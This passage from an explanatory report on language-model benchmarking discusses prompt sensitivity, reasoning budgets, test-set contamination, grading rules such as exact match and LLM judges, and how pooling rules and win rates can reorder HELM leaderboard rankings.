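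Newer commercial models also lost points. Averaged over the kinds of change, the worst drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate, but its average drop from typos and similar damage fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning seems to help more with differences in how the evaluator asks than with errors in the question.

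Other evidence suggests that prompts matter less than these results imply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid grading, which marks correct answers wrong if they are in an unexpected form. For four open models, the correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92 when a language model did the grading. *MÖVE* (2026), a suite for the German public sector, tested 15 models with more and less specific prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Strong models scored above weak ones whatever the prompt, but models in the middle had similar scores and moved several places in the ranking.

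A large difference in a pooled score will probably remain after a reasonable change of prompt, but Gemini's lead of 0.005 on HELM Capabilities might not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, recommends publishing the exact prompt template and the number of variants tried, and labelling a ranking "protocol-sensitive" if it reverses under reasonable alternatives. It recommends the same checks for safety tests, but treats prompt sensitivity there as a concern to investigate because most of the evidence comes from capability tests.

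### How long a model may reason

A model's score now also depends on how much it writes before it answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that collects such figures, reports that the small model Qwen3 4B scores 55.9% on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7% with it off. Companies let users set how much a model reasons, often with levels from low to maximum.

One solution is to turn reasoning off for every model. Stanford CRFM did this for HELM Arabic, so it had to exclude models that always reason. This makes the conditions alike, but users who normally leave reasoning on learn little about how the models would perform for them.

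Another way to standardize conditions is to give every model the same number of tokens. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. With 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led on school mathematics with 62.4%, against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 94.9%. The leader also changed on competition mathematics and science questions, though some of these leads were too small to be significant. With 512 tokens, the smallest model came first on the science questions with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably won because more of its answers fitted within the limit.

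Even the highest limit, 4,096 tokens, was too low for some models. Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the science questions. On competition mathematics at that limit, GPT-OSS led when all items counted, but Qwen-3 led on the items that all four models had finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both measures legitimate, since one tests whether a model can answer within a token limit and the other whether it can answer given enough tokens. Higher limits did not always help. Even with unfinished answers excluded, models answered 3% to 19% of items correctly at a lower limit but incorrectly at a higher one, depending on the model and dataset.

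Evaluators cannot equalize conditions by setting every model's reasoning effort to "high". *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens available to them, so raising the limit would have changed little. It recommends reporting the tokens that models actually use. The effect of the setting also differs between models. When *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared models as graders of proofs, more effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 despite using about four times as many reasoning tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts its own amount of reasoning and does not accept a fixed budget, so an evaluator could not have matched it to the others.

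The differences remain large in current models. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found that raising GPT-5.6 Terra's effort did not improve its average score. On one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol and used about a fifth of the tokens. On another group, Sol scored 27.1 points higher than Sonnet and used about four times as many tokens. A reader who cares about cost might choose Sonnet for the first group of tasks, although Sol ranks higher on both.

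Some evaluators now treat each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entrant. *Chartography* (2026), a test of reading professional charts, ranks "GPT-5.6 Sol (max reasoning)" rather than GPT-5.6 Sol. It tests twelve model families at both a default and a higher setting. *GIM* (2026) counts every combination of model and reasoning level as a separate test taker. This is more transparent than giving each model one row, but readers must decide which rows to compare.

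### Models that have seen the answers

Identical prompts don't make a test fair if one model was trained on the answers. HELM publishes its test items, so a dishonest developer could train a model on them. To demonstrate this, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained small versions of three old models, BART, T5 and GPT-2, directly on HELM Lite's test sets. The models had between 23 million and 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

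In one experiment, each model was trained on all but one of the ten scenarios. The table shows some results for a BART model with 69 million parameters, next to the best score on the public leaderboard on May 1, 2025. This model was not trained on OpenBookQA.

| Scenario | Leaderboard's best model | Its score | Small BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Medical licensing questions | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 86.5% |
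| Legal tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| School mathematics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA (not seen) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The small BART would have ranked first on all nine scenarios it had trained on. On OpenBookQA it did worse than guessing, so it was probably not choosing among the options. HELM Lite ranks models by the share of other models they beat, averaged over the scenarios. With first place on nine scenarios and last place on one, this model would score 0.9 out of 1, even though it had no useful ability.

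Training on a single scenario had a similar effect. A small T5 model scored 94.7% on the scenario it had trained on and averaged 4.9% on the others. But scores did not always collapse on a scenario left out of training. When Hasan and colleagues held out the web-search questions without passages, two of the three BART models still scored above 70%, probably because the training data included HELM Lite's version of these questions with passages. Holding out a scenario reveals memorisation only if its answers do not appear elsewhere in the suite.

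The experiment was a deliberate worst case. It shows that cheating is easy, but it is not evidence that any company on the leaderboard cheated. Accidental exposure is a more ordinary risk, because developers train on huge amounts of web text that may contain public test items. In 2022, Liang and colleagues compiled the evidence of exposure they could find. Based on what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-3, they listed weak evidence that text-davinci-002, the most accurate model in their evaluation, had been exposed to several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. They could not check most models because the developers had not released the training data.

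Hasan and colleagues recommend supplementing public tests with private or regularly renewed items and developing ways to detect whether a model has already seen the test items. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions or check the grading, whereas HELM's records allow both. Renewed items change the test, so evaluators must rerun older models before comparing them with new ones.

### Models that change or disappear

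Evaluators often cannot run older models again. Many of the models in HELM ran on their developers' computers, and evaluators sent them prompts through an API. The developer can change such a model without changing its name. Liang and colleagues recorded the time of each query and the model version where they could, but some companies did not publish their changes. The evaluation was so large that a model might have changed partway through, and the researchers had to assume that none did. They also mention reports that models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt when the answers should be identical, so a repeat run can differ even if nobody has changed the model.

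Some published results come from model versions that outsiders could never test. Mai and Liang note that the papers introducing GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 reported results from private snapshots. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can try it with a better prompt, a larger reasoning budget or new items, so its row in the response matrix stays empty in any column added later.

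## Grading answers as right or wrong by exact match

Each grade in a response matrix depends on both the model's answer and the grading rule. Most rules give the same grade when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but whether "Paris, France" gets credit when the answer key contains only "Paris" depends on the rule.

### The matching rules

**Exact match** requires the output to equal the reference character for character, and HELM uses it for MMLU and several other multiple-choice datasets. **Quasi-exact match** compares the two after lowercasing them and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces. HELM uses it for many short written answers, such as "True" or "False" when a model is asked whether a comment is toxic.

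**Prefix match** is more lenient than exact match. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023), which mostly follows HELM's choice of metrics, gives an output a score of 1 if its normalised text begins with the normalised reference. "Yes, Elmendorf" is therefore marked correct when the reference is "Yes".

**F1** gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, $P$, is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The score combines them:

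$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

HELM uses F1 for its questions about stories and web searches, where answers may be several words long. The table applies all four rules to the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference "Paris".

| Output | Exact | Quasi-exact | Prefix | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| paris. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, France | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
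| The capital is Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, removing the article leaves three words, one of which is in the reference. Precision is therefore 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.50. A person would accept all four answers, but only the first gets full marks under every rule.

The more lenient rules also give credit to bad answers. "Paris or Lyon" passes under prefix match, and "not Paris" has an F1 of 0.67, higher than the correct sentence "The capital is Paris". Normalisation does not help when two correct answers use different words or symbols. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced two question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the reference was "zero".

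Dataset designers can reduce such mistakes by listing several correct references. According to CRFM's *Metrics*, a page of the HELM documentation, the software compares the output with each correct reference and keeps the best score. Adding "Paris, France" to the key would make the third output in the table count as correct, but someone has to anticipate each acceptable wording. HELM also has special rules for some subjects, such as competition mathematics, where it accepts any answer mathematically equivalent to the reference, so 0.5 can match 1/2.

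### Why evaluators use zeros and ones

Grading by exact match costs almost nothing because it only compares two strings. In 2022, HELM also used human raters to judge whether models could write convincing disinformation, but time and cost limited this evaluation to 6 of its 30 models.

String comparison gives the same result every time. Anyone with the saved outputs can repeat the grading or try another rule, even after a company has withdrawn the model.

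Grading each answer as right or wrong gives different datasets a common unit. Accuracy on anatomy questions and on film reviews, for example, is the share of items answered correctly. Other metrics are harder to combine. On one of its search scenarios, HELM scores a model by 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so a model that ranks that passage third gets 0.33. It isn't obvious that this is equivalent to answering a third of the anatomy questions correctly.

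Binary grades also suit item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain each grade by the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. The standard versions require every grade to be 1 or 0. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They kept 48 benchmarks after checking for reliability, but only 37 of those had the binary grades needed for their item-level analysis. The analysis left out both summarising datasets and the story and web-search questions, because their grades measure degrees of overlap.

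### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

A grader can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, $f$ the share of its correct answers that the grader fails, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that the grader passes. The observed score $s$ is then

$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly but often adds an explanation, so exact match rejects 20% of its correct answers. Model B answers 700 correctly but more briefly, and exact match rejects 2% of its correct answers. If no wrong answer passes, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.686, which puts B 4.6 points ahead even though its true accuracy is ten points lower. If the rejection rate for B's correct answers stays at 2%, B outscores A whenever exact match rejects more than 14.25% of A's correct answers.

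A larger test would narrow the margins of error around 0.64 and 0.686 without correcting the ranking, so the wrong order would look more certain.

Grading errors distort a comparison less when they affect both models equally. If $f$ and $g$ are the same for both, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-f-g$, so the gap shrinks but the order stays correct as long as $f+g<1$. Exact match is more likely to mislead when the models phrase their answers differently, as happened when Claude 3 answered MMLU questions in full sentences.

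Some users would want to count A's correct answers in the wrong format as failures. If a company's software accepts only a one-word answer, it can't use a correct answer inside a sentence. A score of 0.64 may then be a fair measure of how often the model gives a usable answer, but it still understates how often the model answers correctly.

### Free-text answers in HELM and a later study

Desai and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared their results with HELM's on the 14 benchmarks and three models that the two evaluations shared. Unlike HELM, they gave no worked examples, set the temperature to 1, and added instructions such as "Respond only with the answer."

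Six of the shared benchmarks were multiple-choice. On the other eight, the models wrote short answers and a program compared them with reference answers. On four of these eight, the three models ranked in a different order than in HELM: WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge; Dyck, which asks for missing closing brackets; bAbI, which asks simple questions about short stories; and a set of abstract pattern puzzles. The correlation with HELM's results averaged 0.25 on these four and 0.74 on the other ten.

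This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only three models. Without ties, the rank correlation between two orderings of three models can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An average of 0.25 would result if two neighbouring models swapped places on three of the benchmarks and the top model fell to last on the fourth.

Desai and colleagues also chose the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, so their average was bound to be low. The other ten include four more benchmarks with written answers, on which the models kept HELM's order. The multiple-choice benchmarks did not have to pass this check, so they must account for most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that exact match always fails on written answers, or that multiple-choice questions always give stable rankings.

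The individual answers are better evidence that grading was at fault. On Dyck, the program could not grade any of Llama 2 70B's answers. Several of the four benchmarks kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens per reply. That is enough for a model that has just seen examples of bare answers, but a model that explains first may reach the limit before it answers.

In bAbI, 52 of the 1,000 items ask for a two-step route. For example, the reference answer for the way from the office to the garden is "west north". The instructions called for a single word, so a model that followed them and wrote "west" scored 0. Of the 53 models, 47 scored 0 on all 52 items. A model that could solve every item would have scored at most 94.8% if it followed the instructions.

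Desai and colleagues compared their grades with HELM's item by item. The two sets agreed closely on school mathematics and on filling in missing data, but differed on the four benchmarks whose rankings had changed.

A score of zero can also mean that the model refused to answer. The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the evaluators marked each refusal wrong. A reader who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, when the low score is mostly due to refusals.

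Worked examples can teach a model the expected format, but they may also change its answers. Desai and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini on detecting toxic comments. With no examples and no instruction about format, almost none of its replies could be graded. Adding examples made many more of them gradable, but it also moved the model's answers towards an even split between toxic and harmless. The examples were evenly split, whereas only 10.8% of the comments in the dataset are toxic. An instruction to respond only with "True" or "False" solved the formatting problem without this shift. HELM's five worked examples may therefore prevent some correct answers from being marked wrong because of their format, while affecting the answers in other ways.

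### Near misses

Binary grades discard information even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose three models answer a multiple-choice question at temperature zero. The first gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 and chooses it. The second gives the correct option 0.49 and chooses another option, to which it gives 0.51. The third gives the correct option only 0.01. The grades are 1, 0 and 0, so the second model gets the same grade as the third, even though the probability it gave the correct option is much closer to the first model's.

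*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the study that combined HELM's MMLU grades with the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities, offers a way to keep this information where it exists. Its IRT model gives the expected grade $\mu_{ij}$ of model $i$ on item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.702\,a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which controls how steeply the expected grade rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an expected grade of 0.5. The researchers fit the abilities and item properties by reducing the mismatch between observed and expected grades. Observed grades can be fractions such as 0.49 as well as 0 or 1, so one analysis can include both kinds.

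In simulations, adding models scored with probabilities improved estimates of the items' properties more efficiently than adding models scored with binary grades. When the sample already contained precise probabilities, adding noisier binary grades with equal weight could make the estimates worse. The size of the advantage from using probabilities is uncertain for real data, because the researchers chose to give the simulated probabilities less random variation than the binary grades.

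The method also assumes that a probability and a binary grade have the same expected value for the same ability and item. Real tests can easily violate this assumption. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it always chooses the correct option at temperature zero, so its grade is always 1. In the actual MMLU records, the researchers found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two sources' testing procedures.

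Even if a company's interface still shows probabilities, a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for each answer option at the start of its reply.

Other kinds of task allow partial credit. CRFM documents a programming metric that scores each program by the share of its unit tests that it passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.9, but it would score 0 under a rule that requires passing every test. The stricter rule makes sense for someone who needs working software, but it gives the same score to a program with one small fault and a program that does nothing.

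### One attempt at each question

Binary grades also do not show how dependable a model is if it gets only one attempt per question. Suppose model C always answers the same 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and always fails the rest, while model D has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. On a single run, both score about 0.75.

If each model tries every question four times, C answers 75% of the questions correctly all four times, and D only about 32%. But D answers more than 99% correctly at least once, compared with 75% for C. A user who can check the answers and try again may prefer D, while a user who needs the same quality every time would prefer C.

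*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of inconsistency, using questions that most people can answer. It has 544 prompts, in families of four closely related ones. In one picture question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

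The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and across the prompts in a family, these models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models within two points of each other on single-attempt accuracy could therefore differ by almost 12 points on consistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

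These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception, which a text-only suite such as HELM Capabilities does not test, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The study is good evidence that single-attempt accuracy can hide unreliability, but not of how much it hides on a dataset such as MMLU.

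HELM's 2022 robustness score counted a model's worst result across altered versions of each question. Repeating HELM's standard test would reveal less about how stable a model's answers are, because the test runs at temperature zero, where the answers should not change. To measure stability, an evaluator has to reword the questions or raise the temperature.

### Language models as graders

An LLM judge can recognise that "The capital is Paris" is correct when the reference is "Paris". In answer matching, the evaluator gives the judge the question, the reference and the model's reply, and asks whether the reply agrees with the reference. The judge only has to compare the two answers, so it can grade the reply without being able to answer the question itself. Judging a reply to a harmful request is harder because there is usually no reference, and the judge has to apply a rule about what counts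 as harmful or as a refusal.

*Flaw or Artifact?* showed that judges can make rankings more stable under different prompts, but a judge could also be consistently wrong. The judges of mathematical proofs discussed earlier did not fully agree with trusted reference grades. Checking a proof is much harder than matching a short answer, though, so that study probably understates how well judges do on questions like the one about Paris.

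As another check, Desai and colleagues regraded four benchmarks on refusals with a different judge, Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3 30B. All nine of their main findings held, and none of the statistics behind them changed by more than 0.06, so the findings probably don't depend on the quirks of one judge. But two language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human graders.

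Exact match can rank models incorrectly even when it agrees closely with human graders. In the example of models A and B, it wrongly failed 160 of A's answers and 14 of B's. It would agree with a perfect human grader on 91.3% of the 2,000 answers and still put the models in the wrong order.

Suppose instead that a judge fails 3% of each model's correct answers and passes 5% of its wrong ones. It would agree with the perfect grader on 96.5% of the answers, only about five points more than exact match, but A would score 0.786 and B 0.694, which is the right order. The order is right mainly because the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Evaluators who check a judge against people should therefore report agreement separately for each model, and for correct and wrong answers.

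Judges also lack some advantages of string comparison. They cost money to run, they may refuse to grade harmful text, as some did for HELM Safety, and the company that provides a judge may change or withdraw it. For written answers with a short reference, an evaluator can save money by using exact match first and sending only the failed answers to a judge. This works because the judge corrects false failures and exact match passes few wrong answers.

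### Turning graded judgments into zeros and ones

HELM's software can record a judge's verdict as a label, a rating on a scale or a number. For each possible label, it records 1 if the judge chose that label and 0 if not, so a label such as "refused" is easy to put in a binary response matrix.

AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark built from regulations and company policies, scores replies on a scale. To make these scores binary, an analyst chooses a cut-off and gives 1 to every reply that reaches it and 0 to the rest. The cut-off matters most for replies with middling scores, such as one that declines a harmful request but still gives some of the information.

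In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 100 replies from each of two models, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial refusal and 0 for compliance.

| Model | Refusals | Partial refusals | Compliant replies | Average grade | Score if only 1 passes | Score if 0.5 also passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| F | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

E looks safer by the average grade and the lenient cut-off, but F looks safer by the strict one. The strict cut-off is more suitable if partial refusals still reveal dangerous details, but it penalises E for harmless replies if they contain only general information. HELM Safety averages two judges' grades, which creates the same kind of middle value on HarmBench when the judges disagree. If the evaluators publish the original judgments, readers can apply another cut-off and see whether the ranking changes.

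## Averages and win rates over unlike datasets

Once the answers are graded, an evaluator still has to combine scores from datasets that differ in size, difficulty and metric. Several reasonable ways of doing this can produce different rankings from the same grades.

### Three pooling rules

Let $X_{ij}$ be the grade of model $i$ on item $j$, and let $\bar{X}_{id}$ be model $i$'s average grade on dataset $d$. There are $N$ items, $T$ datasets and $M$ models.

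The **item average** counts every item equally:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} X_{ij}$$

The **average of dataset averages** counts every dataset equally, however many items it has:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d} \bar{X}_{id}$$

The **mean win rate** ignores the size of the differences and counts only how often a model beats the others:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq i} W_{ikd}$$

Here $W_{ikd}$ is 1 if model $i$'s average on dataset $d$ is higher than model $k$'s, 0 if it is lower, and ½ if they tie.

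The next table applies the rules to models A, B and C from the invented example.

| Model | Knowledge | Safety | Item average | Average of dataset averages | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.167 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.583 | 0.50 |

C ranks last by the item average and first by the average of dataset averages, and it ties with the other models on mean win rate. They tie because A ranks first, B second and C third on knowledge, and the order is reversed on safety, so each model wins half of its comparisons.

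Each rule gives a different probability. The item average is the chance that a model passes an item drawn at random from the whole pool. The average of dataset averages is the chance that it passes an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen dataset. The mean win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset, counting a tie as half a win.

### The choice of weights

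Both averages are weighted sums of the dataset averages. The item average gives knowledge a weight of 0.75, because six of the eight items test it. The average of dataset averages gives it 0.5. If $w$ is the weight on knowledge and $1-w$ the weight on safety, A scores $0.667w$, B always scores 0.5, and C scores $1-0.833w$. C leads if $w$ is below 0.6, B leads between 0.6 and 0.75, and A leads above 0.75, so the top model depends on how much the evaluator cares about safety.

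The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its importance. If HELM Safety counted every item in its five source datasets equally, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would make up 99% of the result and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%. If it counts the datasets equally, each request in SimpleSafetyTests has as much weight as 585 BBQ questions. Neither set of weights comes from a judgment about which risks matter most. Some evaluators reduce the imbalance by capping the number of items. Stanford CRFM did this for HELM Arabic, using at most 1,000 randomly chosen items from each subset.

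How designers group datasets also affects the weights. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) give the example of two models that score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 on four datasets. The models tie if each dataset counts separately. If the designers merge the first two into one scenario, the first model wins one scenario out of three and falls behind.

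HELM's designers merged 40 datasets into 16 core scenarios. Merging is usually meant to stop one skill from counting several times. If the merged datasets tested the same skill, they should rank models more similarly than datasets from different scenarios do. Perlitz and colleagues compared the rankings and found no such pattern.

Other decisions change the weights less visibly. Under the item average, removing a copied item such as K4, or an item that every model answers the same way, reduces its dataset's share of the total. An evaluator can also let the results determine the weights, as Epoch AI does in an index that gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks.

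### Why a new model can reorder the others

HELM's first two general suites used mean win rate. For HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues considered it dubious to average metrics as different as exact match, F1 and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A win rate avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the models within each scenario. They acknowledged that a win rate means nothing by itself and depends on which models are compared.

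To see how, suppose model D joins the invented example, with five of the six knowledge items correct and neither safety item passed.

| Model | Mean win rate without D | Mean win rate with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | – | 0.583 |

On knowledge, A now beats two of its three rivals, for a win rate of 0.667. On safety, it ties with D and loses to the other two, for 0.167. Its average win rate is 0.417, so A has fallen behind B although neither model changed an answer. Either kind of average would have left the scores of A and B unchanged.

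The result also depends on how the evaluator treats ties. Perlitz and colleagues count only strict wins in their version of HELM's formula, so a tie earns nothing. Under that version, A falls to 0.333 and D gets 0.50, level with B and C instead of ahead of them.

The property that fails here is **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, which requires the order of two models to depend only on how those two compare, not on how any third model performs.

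Adding models to a comparison can even reverse the order of two others. In another example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three datasets and a second scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second wins on two of the three. Adding a third model that scores 9 on every dataset ties the first two, with a mean win rate of 0.667 each. If a fourth model also scores 9 on every dataset, the first model leads by 0.778 to 0.667, because it beats both weaker models on all three datasets while the second loses to them on the last.

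OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model swapped places at the top of HELM depending on whether the comparison included Cohere's medium-sized model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because companies often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses as the largest one but do slightly worse on everything, so including them raises its win rate. A company could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model, though the researchers don't suggest that anyone has.

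*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's MMLU results to show that adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. It ranked models on each subject by their average position on accuracy, response time and output length. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude to fifth and GPT-3.5 to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude down the speed ranking. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

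### What social choice theory implies

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It applies to benchmarks if each dataset counts as a voter that ranks the models. Mean win rate then gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

The best-known result in the field is the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models and two datasets, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

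- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always returns a complete ranking without contradictions.
- If every dataset ranks one model above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how each dataset orders those two.
- No single dataset determines the result regardless of the others.

The third condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's version keeps the list of models fixed and changes only the positions of the other models. Adding or removing a model, as in the example with D, is the closest equivalent for a leaderboard.

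An alternative to the Borda count is pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if more voters prefer it. This rule meets the third condition but can produce a cycle, in which no ranking agrees with every majority. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle on formal logic when they treated accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

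Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use only rankings, so it does not imply that every benchmark ranking is arbitrary, although it is sometimes read that way. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine scores, and they apply the theorem only to the ordinal kind. When scores are averaged, D never affects the order of A and B. However, an evaluator who uses an average has to assume that a gain of 0.1 on one dataset is worth the same as on another, an assumption Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

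The theorem also leaves open whether a contradiction will arise on any particular benchmark, because it shows only that no rule works for every possible combination of rankings, and real benchmarks produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested this on sets of three to five models from HELM's MMLU results. With three measures of accuracy as voters, pairwise majority always gave a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 81% of cases. Over all the combinations of metrics they tested, it did so in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

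They also give conditions that guarantee a consistent result when the number of voters is odd. One is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it. On questions about human aging, for example, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With these three measures as the voters, GPT-4 is in the middle of the line and beats each of the other models on two measures.

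These percentages describe disagreement between metrics rather than datasets, and few users would give the length of a multiple-choice answer the same weight as its accuracy. The study is better evidence of when pooling causes problems than of how often it does so on an ordinary leaderboard. Problems were rare when the metrics measured nearly the same thing and more common when they measured different things.

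Zhang and Hardt found a similar pattern across tasks in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more the tasks disagreed about the ranking of the models, the more the overall ranking changed after alterations that should not have mattered. The invented example suggests why. If the models ranked in the same order on knowledge and safety, any weights would give that order, but because the two orders differ, which model comes first depends on the weights. This is awkward for a holistic suite, whose designers deliberately choose dissimilar tasks. The pattern held for cardinal benchmarks too, so it affects averages as well as win rates.

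### How stable HELM's rankings were

In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues measured how much HELM's ranking depended on its designers' choices. They used the published results of 37 models on the 16 core scenarios, which contained about 65,000 items. To imitate a different choice of scenarios, they drew at random from the 16, so that a draw might include one scenario twice and omit another. They did this 1,000 times and compared the resulting rankings with the original.

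They summarised each comparison with a measure called Decision Impact on Reliability, or DIoR:

$$\mathrm{DIoR} = \text{lower limit of the 95\% interval for } f(s_{c_0}, s_c)$$

Here $s_{c_0}$ is the original result, $s_c$ is the result after a random redraw, and $f$ measures their agreement, for instance as the correlation between two rankings. A high value means the ranking would probably have changed little if the designers had chosen differently.

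The rankings depended heavily on which scenarios were chosen, and they became much less reliable with fewer scenarios. A different set of 16 could easily have produced a different ranking and a different top model. Merging datasets into scenarios also reduced reliability, with top-ranked pairs of models swapping places 22% of the time, compared with 14% when each of the 40 datasets counted separately.

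The choice of items mattered much less. With a tenth of the items in each scenario, the ranking was nearly unchanged, and even with a four-hundredth, the models fell into the same small groups. A quarter of the computation kept the average rate of swaps between models two places apart below 5%. Adjacent models often swapped places even with as many items as the full benchmark uses. The researchers concluded that, on HELM as it stood, "discussing the top model is pointless."

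The contrast arises because HELM had tens of thousands of items but only 16 scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues compare this to drawing conclusions about human psychology from 16 people. An evaluator who wants to save money should therefore cut items before scenarios. HELM also ran every item with the same three sets of worked examples. The researchers found that spreading the available sets across different items would have given more reliable results at the same cost.

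The study treats the 16 scenarios as a random sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. HELM's designers selected the scenarios to cover particular uses, and someone who cares about exactly those uses has no reason to resample them. The result matters more to readers who take the ranking as a guide to general language ability. The study covers only one suite, and its models are now several years old, so its percentages may not apply to current leaderboards.

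### Cheaper evaluation with Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues used these findings to design Flash-HELM, which ranks a new model with less computation. They assumed that few people care whether a weak model is 28th or 31st, and that the order near the top matters more.

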